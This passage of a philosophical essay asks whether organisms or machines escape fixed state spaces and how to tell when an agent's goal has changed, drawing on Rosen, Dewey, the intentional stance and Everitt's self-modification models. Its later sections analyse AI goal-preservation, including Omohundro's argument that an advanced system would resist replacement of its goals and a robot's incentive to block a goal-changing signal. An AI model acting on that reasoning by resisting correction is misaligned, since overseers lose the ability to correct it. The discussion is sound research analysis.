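An agent can also learn a great deal within C(A). In one of Lu's examples, a teacher secretly chooses some of the last three binary digit positions. When the agent asks about a number, the teacher says 1 if an odd number of the digits in those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6, which end in 011, 101 and 110, and hears 0, 1 and 1. Two rules still fit these answers, so the teacher may have chosen either the last two positions or only the third from the end. The question about 6 was wasted, because the first two answers already determined its answer. If the agent had asked about 1 instead, it would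 have identified the rule and could then have answered for every number without the teacher.

More generally, when r independent yes-or-no facts separate the possible rules in such a family, the agent needs at most r questions, and no deterministic method can guarantee success with fewer. The agent learns r bits from the teacher and generates infinitely many answers from them. But it must also know which rules are possible, which can be harder to learn. Lu proves that no program can find, for every pair of programs that always answer 0 or 1, a finite set of test questions that would reveal any difference between them.

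The proof uses a program that always prints 0 and another that prints 1 on input t if a program p halts within t steps. If p halts, the two differ, so an adequate test set must contain an input on which the second prints 1. If p never halts, the second never prints 1. A program that always found adequate test sets would therefore solve the halting problem.

In practice, an agent may stop consulting its teacher too soon. Lu simulated learners that stopped when their predictions no longer changed. In one setting, 193 of 600 stopped with an error rate above 2%. Learners that knew which questions were decisive were always right and used fewer answers. The tasks were small and artificial, so the results illustrate the theorem but do not show how real AI systems learn.

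An agent can lack information for reasons unrelated to the halting problem. Suppose a robot's owner privately decides whether it should go to A or B, and the robot observes the same things either way. Lu shows that no amount of computation or self-revision can guarantee the right choice, but that one truthful message is enough. If the owner may choose again every day, the robot needs a new message every day. It can follow a fixed policy of going to the place named in the latest message, but over an endless life, its series of goals might still be one that no Turing machine could generate without the messages.

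## Do living agents escape every state space fixed in advance?

A robot that obeys its owner's daily messages can go to A or B, but it can't go anywhere its design doesn't provide for. Every machine seems to be limited in this way. Its definition fixes its possible states and inputs, and everything it does later stays within that space. Organisms seem to add to the space. They grow new kinds of parts, find new uses for old ones, and come to want things that no organism wanted before.

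Metamorphosis is a good example. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues note in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) that a caterpillar's brain is almost totally destroyed and rebuilt as the insect becomes an adult. An insect trained as a caterpillar keeps what it learned, but must now use it in a body that flies and drinks nectar instead of one that crawls and eats leaves.

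This objection is stronger than the one from fixed rules. The theorem that a fixed machine can carry out every policy assumes that someone can specify in advance what counts as an input. If organisms acquire new kinds of inputs, parts and goals that no earlier description covers, the theorem may not apply to them.

### Rosen's closed loops

The mathematical biologist Robert Rosen began to develop a version of this objection in the 1950s. He borrowed two of Aristotle's terms. The material cause of a thing is what it is made from, and its efficient cause is what makes it. When an enzyme turns sugar into something else, the sugar is the product's material cause and the enzyme is its efficient cause.

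Enzymes don't last, so the cell has to make new ones, and something in the cell has to do the making. Rosen's metabolism–repair systems describe this with three functions, which Abramsky and colleagues write as

B = f(A), f = Φ(B), Φ = β(f)

Metabolism, f, turns materials A into products B. Repair, Φ, uses those products to make f again. Replication, β, makes Φ. Something must then make β, and this regress could continue forever. Rosen stopped it by setting β = B, so that the products of metabolism also carry out replication. Every maker in the system is then made by another part of it. Rosen called such a system "closed to efficient causation", although materials and energy still flow through it.

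This is more than ordinary feedback. A thermostat's switch affects the room's temperature and the temperature affects the switch, but neither manufactures the other.

Rosen held that a material system is an organism exactly when it is closed in this way, and that no machine is. *In defense of mechanism* (Wells, 2006) reconstructs his argument. Rosen calls a natural system a mechanism if a machine can simulate every model of it. A mechanism has a largest model, which is finite and contains all the others. In a machine, hardware makes things by working on software, so only hardware can make hardware. If nothing in a machine makes one of its parts, we can add another part that does, but Rosen argues that the larger machine will also have at least one unmade part. Only an infinite machine could make all its parts, and a mechanism's largest model is finite.

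Rosen's followers describe the status of this result in different ways. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) says that Rosen proved mathematically that a closed system has no largest model. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) calls the claim a conjecture, but adds that Rosen showed it rigorously. According to both papers, he accepted that computers can simulate many, perhaps most, of an organism's activities, but denied that any simulation could be complete.

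### A program with a closed loop

Roli and colleagues acknowledge that Mossio, Longo and Stewart modelled Rosen's diagram in a computable form in 2009. Such models use the lambda calculus, a notation in which functions can take functions, including themselves, as arguments. The lambda calculus can compute exactly what Turing machines can.

Abramsky and colleagues describe a general solution to Rosen's equations in this notation, but a simpler one is easy to check by hand:

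- B takes anything, x, and returns a function whose value is always x;
- f is the function whose value is always B;
- Φ is B(f), the function whose value is always f.

Then f(A) = B, which satisfies the first equation, and Φ(B) = f, which satisfies the second. Since β is B, β(f) = B(f) = Φ, which satisfies the third. Each of the three functions is the output of another, yet a few lines of ordinary code can run the whole loop, so this circularity alone does not make a system uncomputable.

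The model captures very little biology. Nothing in it wears out, the materials A make no difference, and a programmer had to write f and B before the loop could run. Cells face a corresponding difficulty, since parts that produce one another must all be present before any of them can work. The biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr calls this the "starting problem". But a new cell doesn't start from scratch either, because it inherits working parts from its parent. Abramsky and colleagues say that a large gap remains between the mathematics and any plausible biological mechanism.

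Wells replies more generally that Rosen's argument is "fundamentally misconceived", because closed causal loops are essential to machines. In a Turing machine, for example, the control state affects what the head writes, and what the head has written can later affect the control state. Wells was responding to ecological psychologists, who study perception as a relation between an animal and its surroundings, and who had used Rosen's argument against computational models of the mind.

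A follower of Rosen could answer that this is only feedback, because the tape doesn't build the head. A closer match would be two programs on a universal machine's tape that keep rewriting each other, since each makes the other. But Rosen would point out that nothing in the system makes its hardware, which includes the interpreter that runs both programs and the processor below it.

Rosen would be right about the computer, but this doesn't settle what the computer can represent. A model of a cell has to represent the cell making its enzymes, but it doesn't have to make the processor it runs on. If Rosen's regress is sound, it shows that an organism is not a computer, which is weaker than showing that no computer can match what an organism does.

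### New uses for old parts

Kampis, who argued that every self-modifying program needs a fixed interpreter, also developed an account of living systems that relies less on closed loops. His book *Self-Modifying Systems in Biology and Cognitive Science* (1991) describes component systems, which build and destroy their own components, as a cell builds and breaks down proteins. Any component has more properties than its present role uses, and different properties can start to matter when it meets something new.

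Kampis compared this to a shifting reading frame. A cell reads the letters of a gene in threes, so it reads CATCATCAT as CAT CAT CAT if it starts at the first letter, but as ATC ATC if it starts at the second. The same letters then code for something else.

The lens of a duck's eye contains large amounts of an enzyme that helps process sugar in other tissues. In the lens, the enzyme is useful because it is clear and bends light. A model that covered only the enzyme's chemical reactions would have no variable for either property, so it could not represent or predict this new role.

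The AI researcher Ben Goertzel took up component systems in *Chaotic Logic* (1994), but he modelled the components as programs that act on one another and produce new programs. An ordinary computer can run such a model, and the supply of possible components is unlimited. A program can also change roles, because its instructions can be another program's data. But it has only the properties that the programming language gives it, whereas a physical component has others, such as a refractive index, that might turn out to be useful later. Goertzel's approach therefore represents the unlimited supply of components better than the surplus of properties in each one.

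Roli and colleagues build their argument on this surplus. They use the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance" for the opportunities and obstacles in an agent's surroundings, such as a step it can climb or a locked door that keeps it out. A screwdriver can tighten screws, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. Nobody can deduce one of these uses from another, and Roli and colleagues argue that nobody can list them all in advance.

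Roli and colleagues contrast this with a planning program, which could deduce that an engine block cracks coconuts if it had been told that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. The program would be relying on categories that someone had supplied. They compare a program's world to a box of Lego, in which the bricks allow a vast number of combinations but only of predetermined kinds. Someone with sticky tape and a knife can make pieces that the maker of the bricks never defined.

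A robot that could explore would be no better off, in their view. Moving at random, it might bump into the engine block and register that the block is hard and sharp, but it would have no reason to single out those properties as useful for opening a coconut. If the task takes several steps and no step brings a sign of progress, the robot can succeed only by luck.

### Goals and relevance

Something is useful only to an agent with a goal, so Roli and colleagues also have to explain where goals come from. They start with how an organism maintains itself. They use the word "constraint" for a part that affects a process without being used up by it, such as an enzyme that speeds up a reaction or a blood vessel that directs the flow of nutrients. An organism's constraints depend on one another, and the organism has to keep doing work to renew them.

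According to Roli and colleagues, a system that maintains itself like this has a basic goal of its own, which is to go on existing. Once it can also regulate its exchanges with its surroundings, some things are good for it and others are bad. They say that a program has no goals because nothing matters to it, and that its inputs entirely determine its outputs.

Roli and colleagues' point about inputs does not fit an interactive machine, whose outputs also depend on its memory. Their account of goals is more plausible, but it directly explains only the goal of staying alive. A violinist who comes to care about teaching was presumably trying to stay alive both before and after the change, so that goal does not directly explain her new one. For goals like hers, they add that goals, actions and affordances keep changing one another. Acting on one goal changes what the agent can do next, which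 can lead to a new goal, as when the violinist takes on a pupil to pay the rent and finds that she enjoys teaching.

Jaeger and colleagues go a step further back. Before an agent can solve a problem, it must pick out the features of its situation that bear on the problem. They call this "relevance realization", and they give several reasons why no formal procedure can do all of it:

- Nobody can specify the set of features that might be relevant, even for a single situation.
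- Relevant features have no property in common across situations, so we can't define them as a class.
- One relevant feature generally can't be inferred from another.
- If a program searches for the right features, it needs to know where to search, and finding that out is a further search problem, and so on without end.

They argue that rules of thumb don't help, because an agent has to recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can apply the right rule. In their view, an agent turns an open situation into a formal problem by deciding what is relevant.

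The endless series of searches would be fatal to any agent that had to begin with nothing, but organisms begin with inherited responses. In Jaeger and colleagues' own example, a bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison. It doesn't have to work out that sugar is relevant, because its ancestors varied, those that responded usefully survived, and it inherited their responses. A fixed machine could start with the same responses, and with rules for revising them after failures, so its search would stop where the bacterium's does.

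Jaeger and colleagues would object that the machine's goals came from a programmer, whereas the bacterium's are its own. This is a serious objection to using the machine to explain the bacterium, but it gives no reason to expect the two to behave differently. Roli and colleagues consider the objection that an organism and a sophisticated algorithm imitating it may be impossible to tell apart, and reply that their account also covers self-repair and explains more. Neither advantage would show that the algorithm must behave differently from the organism.

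The argument from life to uncomputability mixes several kinds of claim.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Cells make the enzymes and membranes that keep them going | Empirical, and well supported |
| A closed system has no largest model (Rosen) | Offered as a theorem about Rosen's own definitions; Wells rejects the argument |
| Self-maintenance gives a system goals, and programs have none | Philosophical premise |
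| Nobody can list all the uses of an object or deduce them from one another | Philosophical premise, supported by examples |
| No formal procedure can fully determine what is relevant | Philosophical premise, supported by the regress of searches |
| Any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and axioms that a program can list, leaves some truths unproved (Gödel) | Theorem about arithmetic, applied to organisms by analogy |
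| Some behaviour of organisms is not Turing-computable | Conclusion drawn from the premises, not a theorem |

### What "cannot be listed" leaves open

Roli and colleagues move from the claim that we can't list an organism's possibilities to the claim that no algorithm can handle them. A very short program shows why this doesn't follow. It prints every string of 0s and 1s, shortest first:

0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000, …

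Any text, engineering drawing or computer program can be coded as such a string, so each of them appears at some point. One line of instructions fixes the whole space in advance, even though the space contains designs that nobody has imagined.

"Cannot be listed" might mean something stronger, that no program can print all the members of a set and nothing else. This is true of the set of programs that give an answer for every input, since a program that listed exactly those would also list all the computable functions that Ammon discussed. But the short program above prints every member of that set, mixed in with programs that sometimes run for ever. Similarly, even if no machine could list exactly the good uses of an engine block, a machine could still produce any one of them.

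Picking the good uses out of the mixture is harder. A program that checked a billion strings a second would need about 4 × 10¹³ years to check every string of 100 binary digits. Roli and colleagues are right that blind search is hopeless for most problems. But the obstacle is time, which is limited for organisms too. They get round it with inherited responses, memory and trial and error, and the argument doesn't show that those shortcuts are uncomputable.

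Suppose a simulation represents an engine block by its shape, mass and hardness, and a coconut by the force that breaks its shell. Nothing in the code labels the block a coconut cracker, but when a simulated robot drops the coconut on a corner of the block, the shell splits. Roli and colleagues could say that this use was already implicit in the simulation. Similarly, they say that the organisms in Avida, a simulation of digital evolution in which some became predators or parasites, only explored possibilities that the simulation had contained from the start.

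If "implicit" is that broad, everything a program does was implicit in its definition and inputs. But a duck's lens might also have been implicit in the laws of physics and the state of the world long ago. If only explicit possibilities count, the simulated robot has gone beyond them. Roli and colleagues need to show that physics and programs differ in this respect, and the examples of screwdrivers and engine blocks don't show that.

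Roli and colleagues accept that unpredictability is not enough to show that organisms aren't algorithmic, since some programs are so complicated that nobody can find out what they will do except by running them. They also compare their result to Gödel's, saying that we can always extend a model of an organism to cover behaviour it missed but will never reach a model that covers everything. This may be a fair forecast of biology, but it concerns the models that people manage to write, and a Turing machine could match an organism even if nobody ever found that machine.

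A finite table can match any life of limited length with finitely many distinguishable inputs. The table needs no list of goals, so it doesn't matter that nobody could have listed the violinist's possible goals when she was born. This result can still hold if an organism gains a new sense organ, because we can define the inputs as the physical influences that reach the body, measured to some fixed precision, rather than as sights and sounds. The description then already includes the influences that the new organ detects.

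The result fails if differences too small for any fixed precision to capture can change what an organism does. We would then have to ask whether the physical process leading from those differences to behaviour is computable, which is a question about physics. Jaeger and colleagues raise it briefly when they say that physical processes are generally not discrete, but they base their argument on relevance.

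### Programs that add new kinds

Abramsky and colleagues share many of Rosen's concerns but want better formal tools for addressing them. They distinguish three levels of novelty. Variation is a change within a model, such as a change in the amount of each chemical in a simulation of reacting chemicals. Innovation is a change to the model itself, such as adding an equation for a new reaction. Transformation is a change in the language used to write models, such as the concepts available for describing a reaction.

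Calculus has no procedure for adding an equation to a system while someone is solving it, and most programming languages are designed to prevent programs from altering their own code. These are limits of particular tools, since a universal machine can store both a model and the definition of the language the model is written in on its tape, and change either.

Some existing programs do part of this. Genetic programming makes random changes to a population of programs and keeps those that do best at a task. In self-modifying Cartesian genetic programming, the programs can change how many inputs they read, so their designers don't have to fix that number in advance. In Stringmol, small programs behave like molecules that bind to and copy one another. Abramsky and colleagues report that Stringmol has produced both innovation and transformation.

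EvoMachina can also change its own rules of change. It has a "Mutator" that changes other parts of the system and a "MutatorMutator" that changes Mutators, including itself. Abramsky and colleagues doubt that it would ever evolve crossover, the recombination of two parents' material, because its artificial physics is too poor. The ability to rewrite its own rules of change therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will produce interesting novelty. The system also needs a world rich enough for the changes to draw on, which chemistry already provides for a real cell.

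Two of the mathematical tools they discuss bear on Rosen's problem. Domain theory, which the logician Dana Scott founded, includes spaces in which every element is also a function that can act on any element of the same space. Such spaces give a precise meaning to Rosen's B, which is both a product and a maker. To make this possible, the theory has to allow functions that never return a result for some inputs.

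Coalgebra describes things by how they unfold. Unfolding the equation S = ⟨a, b, S⟩ step by step gives the endless sequence a, b, a, b, and so on, even though the equation looks circular. This approach suits an agent whose life is a continuing process with no final answer. Abramsky and colleagues argue that classical Turing machines leave time out because they produce timeless results. Their criticism applies to a machine that computes one value and halts, but not to an interactive machine.

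### Does an orderly life have to be computable?

In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) argue in the opposite direction. A living thing survives only if it responds consistently, because its organisation would soon fall apart if the same state and surroundings led to arbitrary changes. Consistent responses amount to a mechanism, which an algorithm can describe. The organism's structure does the job of a table of rules by fixing how each state leads to the next. Anything that no algorithm could describe would therefore seem unable to support life.

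The argument explains why computational models of organisms work so well, but it isn't a proof. The robot whose direction at each tick depends on whether a certain program halts is consistent, yet no Turing machine can carry out its policy. To infer computability from consistency, we must also assume that nature contains no such process. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands note that nobody has shown undecidability to exist in the physical world, since the known proofs all rely on some infinity in the model. This makes the assumption reasonable but doesn't prove it.

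They themselves do not consider the argument final. They conjecture that life or mind may exploit some non-computational feature of matter, but only a small one, because too much disruption would destroy the order an organism depends on.

One reason they give is an experiment in which Garvie and colleagues used an evolutionary search to design robot controllers directly on a chip of configurable transistors. The evolved circuits depended on physical peculiarities of the chip. They worked much less well on another chip, or even on another part of the same one, and simplified or algorithmic versions did not reproduce their behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that a simple model can leave out what makes a system work, as Kampis would expect. But the omitted details could be computable, so the failure of these versions is only weak evidence of anything uncomputable.

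Their other argument is that if every mental process were computable, each state would follow mechanically from the one before, so an agent could never decide anything and our experience of deciding would have to be false. This assumes that a real decision has to interrupt the chain of causes. Many philosophers reject that premise and hold that a person decides when the causes run through her own reasons and desires.

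It is also unclear how a non-computational ingredient would help. The candidate Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands discuss most is randomness, as in radioactive decay. A random event in the violinist's brain, which no algorithm could have predicted, might turn her towards teaching. But random digits supplied to a Turing machine could change its goals in the same way, and a random cause would not make the choice any more the violinist's own.

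## When has the goal changed, and not only the state?

A machine with fixed rules can switch destinations, but a change of direction isn't necessarily a change of goal. For example, a commuter who takes the bus because the trains are on strike still wants to get to work. At least three descriptions fit a robot on a track that heads for A until it hears a signal, and for B from then on.

In the changing-goal description, the robot starts with a utility function that gives one point for every step towards A. When the signal comes, a second function replaces the first and gives one point for every step towards B.

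In the whole-history description, the robot has a single utility function throughout. A step scores one point if it goes towards A before any signal has come, or towards B after one has. Any other step scores nothing.

In the learning description, the robot only ever wants to move towards its charger, and each step towards it scores one point. At the start, the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the charger being at A, and believes that a signal can sound only if the charger is at B. It therefore heads for A, and a signal makes it certain that the charger is at B. The charger need not exist, because a belief attributed to the robot can be false.

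All three descriptions predict the same step after every sequence of inputs, so even knowing what the robot would do in every possible case would not be enough to choose between them. In all three, the robot's state changes when the signal comes, but this is a change of goal only in the changing-goal description.

### Can every agent have a fixed goal?

The whole-history description may look like a trick that happens to work for a simple robot, but a version of it works for every agent. The AI researcher Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, studied observation-utility maximisers, agents that calculate utility from their own history of actions and observations instead of receiving a reward from outside. A draft of the paper includes a short proof that any agent can take this form. Let π be the agent's policy, and define

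U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one that π prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

An agent can be sure of a score of 1 only by doing whatever π does, so one that maximises U behaves exactly like the original. Everitt and colleagues later made much the same observation about agents that cannot modify themselves.

Readers of the draft argued online about whether this result has any content. One critic compared U to the target of the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a bullseye around the hole. The critic argued that calculating U requires first working out what the original agent would do, so labelling that action "1" and then choosing it because of the label adds nothing. A defender replied that the new agent, even if it contains a copy of the original, still assigns a utility to every possible action and picks the action with the highest, which is all "utility maximiser"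 means.

The proof works, as the defender says, but the critic is right that it explains nothing. In chess, a player who knows that checkmate scores 1 and everything else scores 0 still has to do almost all the work of finding her moves, so saying that she maximises this score can explain them. With Dewey's U, once we can calculate the score, we already know what the agent will do. The construction just redescribes the policy in terms of goals, as the diary machine redescribed it in terms of states.

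Another critic offered a counterexample, a machine whose choices go in a circle. Suppose it always takes an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple. If utility depends only on the fruit, we need

U(apple) > U(banana) > U(cherry) > U(apple)

which is impossible. The defender answered that utility may also depend on inputs and memories. Someone who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich might prefer jam next, and nobody would call her irrational. If the function can take account of which fruits were on offer, it can give 1 to "an apple when the alternative was a banana", and likewise for the other two choices. The critic had already objected that this simply writes the machine's decision rule into its utility function.

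Saying that an agent has a fixed utility function therefore rules out some behavior only if we limit what the function can take into account. No function of the fruit alone fits the circular machine, but a function of whole histories can fit any agent. Similarly, no single function of places fits the robot, because it would have to rank A above B before the signal and B above A afterwards. So the robot's goal has changed if goals are preferences between places, but if goals can be preferences between histories, we never have to say that any agent's goal has changed.

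### Updating an attributed goal

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* describes this freedom more precisely. The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. A theorist who knows a robot's policy imagines an environment that sends the robot inputs and sometimes produces an event called "success", which the robot cannot observe. She may attribute this environment to the robot if no other policy would have a better chance of achieving at least one success in it. The imagined environment represents the robot's beliefs and goal together, and may be nothing like the robot's real surroundings.

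Every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, though it may be trivial. For example, all policies do equally well in an environment where success is impossible, so the theorist can attribute that environment to any system, including a machine that acts at random.

A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that a deterministic policy also has an interpretation in which it is the only best policy. In the imagined environment, an agent that departs from the policy loses any further chance of success. Suppose, for instance, that every input is always possible and that each tick brings success with probability ½, up to and including the tick of the robot's first wrong step, after which success is impossible. A robot that follows its policy for ever is certain to succeed eventually. One whose first wrong step comes at tick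 3 has only three chances, so it succeeds with probability 7/8.

A random policy can never be the only optimal policy, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, which must all be optimal if the mixture is. The framework therefore has no behavioural test that distinguishes agents from other deterministic systems, so a thermostat counts as an agent just as a person does.

The framework also covers what happens to an attributed goal as new inputs arrive. The theorist updates the imagined environment by ordinary Bayesian reasoning on the robot's latest action and input, but with the added assumption that success has not happened yet, even if it has. McGregor and colleagues prove that this rule works and call it value-laden filtering, where "filtering" is the usual name for step-by-step Bayesian updating about something that changes.

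One of their examples, adapted here to parcels, explains the extra condition. A robot has to deliver one parcel and drops it down a chute without seeing whether it arrives. With probability 0.9 it arrives, and any second parcel would then have to go through the left-hand door. With probability 0.1 it doesn't, and the second parcel has to go through the right-hand door. Ordinary updating favours the left-hand door, where a second parcel is nine times as likely to arrive. But the robot needs only one delivery, so a second parcel matters only if the first didn't arrive. Choosing the left-hand door gives a total chance of success of 0.9, while choosing the right-hand door makes success certain. The robot should therefore act as if the first parcel had failed to arrive.

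McGregor and colleagues prove that, under the extra condition, if a policy is optimal for an imagined environment, then the part of it that remains after any possible series of actions and inputs is optimal for the updated environment. This is a version of the mathematician Richard Bellman's planning principle that the rest of a best plan is itself a best plan for the situation in which it starts.

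The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a policy is optimal, but after some possible history without success, another continuation would give a better chance of success. We could build a new policy that copies the old one except after that history, where it switches to the better continuation. This policy would have a better overall chance of success, so the old one was not optimal.

Every deterministic policy is optimal for some imagined environment, and everything the agent does later fits an updated version of that environment. An observer who knows only the agent's behaviour therefore never has to attribute a new goal to it, because she can always explain a change of course, however drastic, as the agent pursuing its old goal in the light of new information.

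She also has some choice about how the updating works. If she cancels every success after the first in the imagined environment, each policy's chance of at least one success stays the same, and ordinary Bayesian updating is enough.

The result can fail if we ask only for the best policy that fits in a limited memory. McGregor and colleagues give a family of tasks in which the agent must open with a special move and then repeat each number the environment shows it. In the smallest interesting case, the special move is 3 and the numbers are 1 and 2. An agent with two memory states does best by using one state to play 3 and the other to play 1, which leaves it unable to repeat a 2.

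Another two-state policy almost always repeats both numbers correctly but very rarely plays 3. It is a bad policy at the start because it nearly always gets the opening wrong. But if it happens to open with 3, it does better from then on than the policy that was best at the start, which is therefore no longer the best two-state policy for the updated task. The agent would need a third state to open correctly and then repeat both numbers.

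Even here, an observer could still interpret the agent as having to do exactly what it does or have no chance of reaching its goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* acknowledges that this interpretation will rarely if ever be a useful explanation, and that the framework has no way to rank one attribution above another. The framework also doesn't distinguish between believing that there are seven biscuits in a jar and believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Both beliefs fit the same state of the world, but someone bad at arithmetic could hold one without the other. An explanatory representation has to describe how an agent thinks about its goal, which the framework doesn't do.

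### Looking inside the agent

The robot's internal structure might distinguish the three descriptions even if its behaviour alone cannot. An engineer could implement each description as a different program. One program stores a destination, which the signal overwrites. Another stores a fixed scoring rule that refers to signals. A third stores a probability that the charger is at A and a fixed instruction to approach the charger.

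Someone with access to the memory could then experiment. If she writes "C" where the first program stores its destination, and the robot plans a route to C and goes around anything in its way, the stored word works as a goal. If she changes the probability in the third program, the robot should change direction and give a different answer when another robot asks where to recharge, which would be evidence that the number works as a belief.

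This test works only if the robot has enough internal structure. The simplest version of the robot has two states, one for before the signal and one for after it, and nothing inside it shows whether they differ in goals or in beliefs. Even the stored probability is ambiguous if the robot uses it only for steering. The third program chooses a direction by comparing 0.6 × 1 for A with 0.4 × 1 for B, but 0.6 and 0.4 could equally well measure how much the robot cares about each place. Only other uses of the stored number, such as advising another robot, could show whether it represents a belief or a goal.

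A brain has far more structure than this, so we might learn more by looking inside the violinist's. If a single change in her brain altered which jobs she applied for, what she daydreamed about and what made her jealous, we would naturally call it a change of goal. But a machine with the same policy could have a different internal structure, so this test might give a different result for it.

### Would it pay to prevent the switch?

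We could also ask what an agent would give up to avoid a change. An agent that expects to lose a goal may have a strong reason to protect it, but it has no reason to stop itself from learning something useful. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, holds that most values would lead an agent to resist any further update to them, since keeping them helps it get almost anything it wants.

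Suppose the robot has ten ticks to live. A signal will come just after tick 4 with probability 0.4, and otherwise there will be no signal at all. In the learning description, it comes exactly when the charger is at B. At the start, the robot gets two offers, each of which costs it a tick of standing still. It can block the signal, so that it hears only silence, or it can find out at once whether the signal is coming and respond immediately. These are its expected scores, if the changing-goal robot judges everything by its original goal:

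| Description | Refuse both offers | Block the signal | Hear it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing goal | 7.6 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Whole history | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Learning | 8.4 | 5.4 | 9 |

In the changing-goal description, for example, a robot that refuses both offers takes ten steps towards A if there is no signal and four if there is one, so its expected number is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. If it blocks the signal, it takes nine for certain, so the changing-goal robot accepts the offer to block it. The learner accepts the offer to hear the signal early, and the whole-history robot refuses both offers.

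The learner gets this right only if it judges each future by what it would know in that future. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a sandwich-delivery drone, which has to evaluate an action with the utility function it will have after taking it. If the robot scored every later step by its present odds, a step towards B would be worth only 0.4 even after a signal, and finding out early would look like a waste of time.

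The two offers distinguish the three descriptions as they stand, but they don't distinguish all agents whose goals change from all agents whose goals stay the same. One reason is that an engineer can remove an agent's incentive to resist a change of goal. Armstrong also discusses agents that are indifferent to changes in their values. Suppose that when the signal arrives, the changing-goal robot receives a bonus equal to the points it would have earned by keeping its old goal. Its three expected scores become 10, 9 and 9, the same as the whole-history robot's, so it refuses both offers even though its goal still changes.

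Fixed utility functions over histories can also imitate learning. Let p(h) be the probability, given everything in history h, that the charger is at A, and define

U*(h) = p(h) × (steps towards A) + (1 − p(h)) × (steps towards B).

Since p(h) depends only on the history, U* is one fixed function of histories. Its expected scores are 8.4, 5.4 and 9, the same as the learner's. Anyone who insists on a whole-history description can therefore keep that description by choosing a different function. Dewey's construction also provides such a function for a robot that gives something up to block the signal, by assigning a score of 1 to histories in which it does so.

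The test also works only for an agent that can foresee the change and prevent it. The two-state robot has no entry in its table for either offer, and adding one would make it a different robot. People can at least consider such offers. If the violinist at twenty-five would have paid to make sure she never came to prefer teaching, that would suggest her goal later changed. If she would have paid for a trial year in a classroom to find out whether it suited her, the learning description would be more plausible. She might have paid for both, or for neither because the idea had never occurred to her.

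### Does the usual model assume an unchanging agent?

Some critics of the standard agent model in AI think it causes trouble here by treating the environment as changeable and the agent's policy as fixed. One of their examples is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's values from its behaviour. The usual methods assume those values stay constant. The critics expect these methods to go wrong with children, and with adults whose lives have changed drastically, because they will attribute changing behaviour to an unchanging goal and assume that goal will persist.

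Suppose the robot takes four steps towards A, hears a signal and then takes six towards B. A program that fits one constant preference between places, allowing for random mistakes, might infer that the robot slightly prefers B and will head there about 60% of the time. In fact, the robot will now head there every time. A program that can choose a new preference for each tick can fit any record perfectly, but it can't predict the next step. To be useful, it needs some limit on how preferences change, such as a rule that they change only after a signal.

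The critics extend their complaint to how people think about themselves. Someone who puts off her tax return may assume she will be just as willing to do it next week, even though each delay makes another more likely. If she thinks of herself as running an unchanging program, she may miss this effect.

A defender of the model can reply that even this worsening habit belongs to one fixed policy, if "policy" is defined broadly enough to cover whole histories. The critics anticipate a version of this reply, in which the model lets some actions and observations modify the policy. They answer that if every part of the policy can change, the basic theorems and methods of reinforcement learning stop working. One sympathetic reader was less sure that the criticism matters much in practice, except as a warning not to mistake the model for reality.

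The reply refutes the claim that a fixed policy cannot represent an agent whose goals change. The critics are right that methods requiring the agent to have one constant preference between places or situations exclude the robot. But that is a result of the restriction, and a method that included the signal in its description of the situation would predict the robot's behavior correctly.

A fixed policy includes every change of course the violinist would make in every possible life, but it does not mark which changes reflect a new goal and which reflect a new belief about how to reach an old one. To tell them apart, we have to decide what kinds of thing a goal can be about, and we usually also have to look at how she is built and what she would do to stay as she is.

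## Would a rational agent choose to change its goals?

The robot on the track could give something up to block a signal that would change its goal. If it could also edit its own program, it could replace its goal at any moment. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently advanced system usually wouldn't replace its goal.

Omohundro reasons that a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions also pursue it. An agent deciding whether to replace its goal can judge the replacement only by its present goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page from Omohundro's organisation, gives the example of a chess robot that would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives another example. If a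 powerful agent switches from wanting as many paperclips as possible to wanting as few as possible, there will probably be fewer paperclips, so an agent that wants paperclips has a reason not to switch.

Omohundro claimed only that "almost all" systems would try to preserve their goals. A system that has become very poor might adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products in return for money. A defeated military system might accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones if it would otherwise be destroyed. In both cases, the agent follows the same reasoning and gives up part of its goal because refusing would serve that goal even worse.

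### Putting goal changes into the model

In the usual model of an agent, its actions affect only the environment. Everitt and colleagues give each action a second part:

aₜ = (wₜ, πₜ₊₁)

Here wₜ is what the agent does in the world at step t, and πₜ₊₁ is the policy that will choose its next action. A robot might step towards A and either keep its present policy or install a different one. In another version of the model, the second part selects the next utility function, and the agent then follows the best policy for that function.

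Strictly, the second part contains a policy's name, such as the text of a program. A policy assigns an action to every history, so there are always more policies than actions, and some policies have no name. If the names are programs, the agent can install only computable policies. The rule for looking up the named policy and following it never changes.

The model also assumes modification-independence, which means that the agent's scores and the inputs it expects depend on what it does in the world, not on which policies or goals it has installed. The agent therefore gets no reward or penalty just for changing itself.

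### Three ways to value the future

An agent in this model has to compare futures in which it has different goals, so it must settle which utility function to score them with and which policy it will follow in them. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent that settle this differently. In each formula, Q is the value of an action, E is the average over the inputs the agent expects, and V is the value of everything that comes later.

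| Agent | Value of an action | Scores the future by | Expects to act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV^π] | its future goal | its present policy |
| Ignorant | Q = E[uₜ + γV^π] | its present goal | its present policy |
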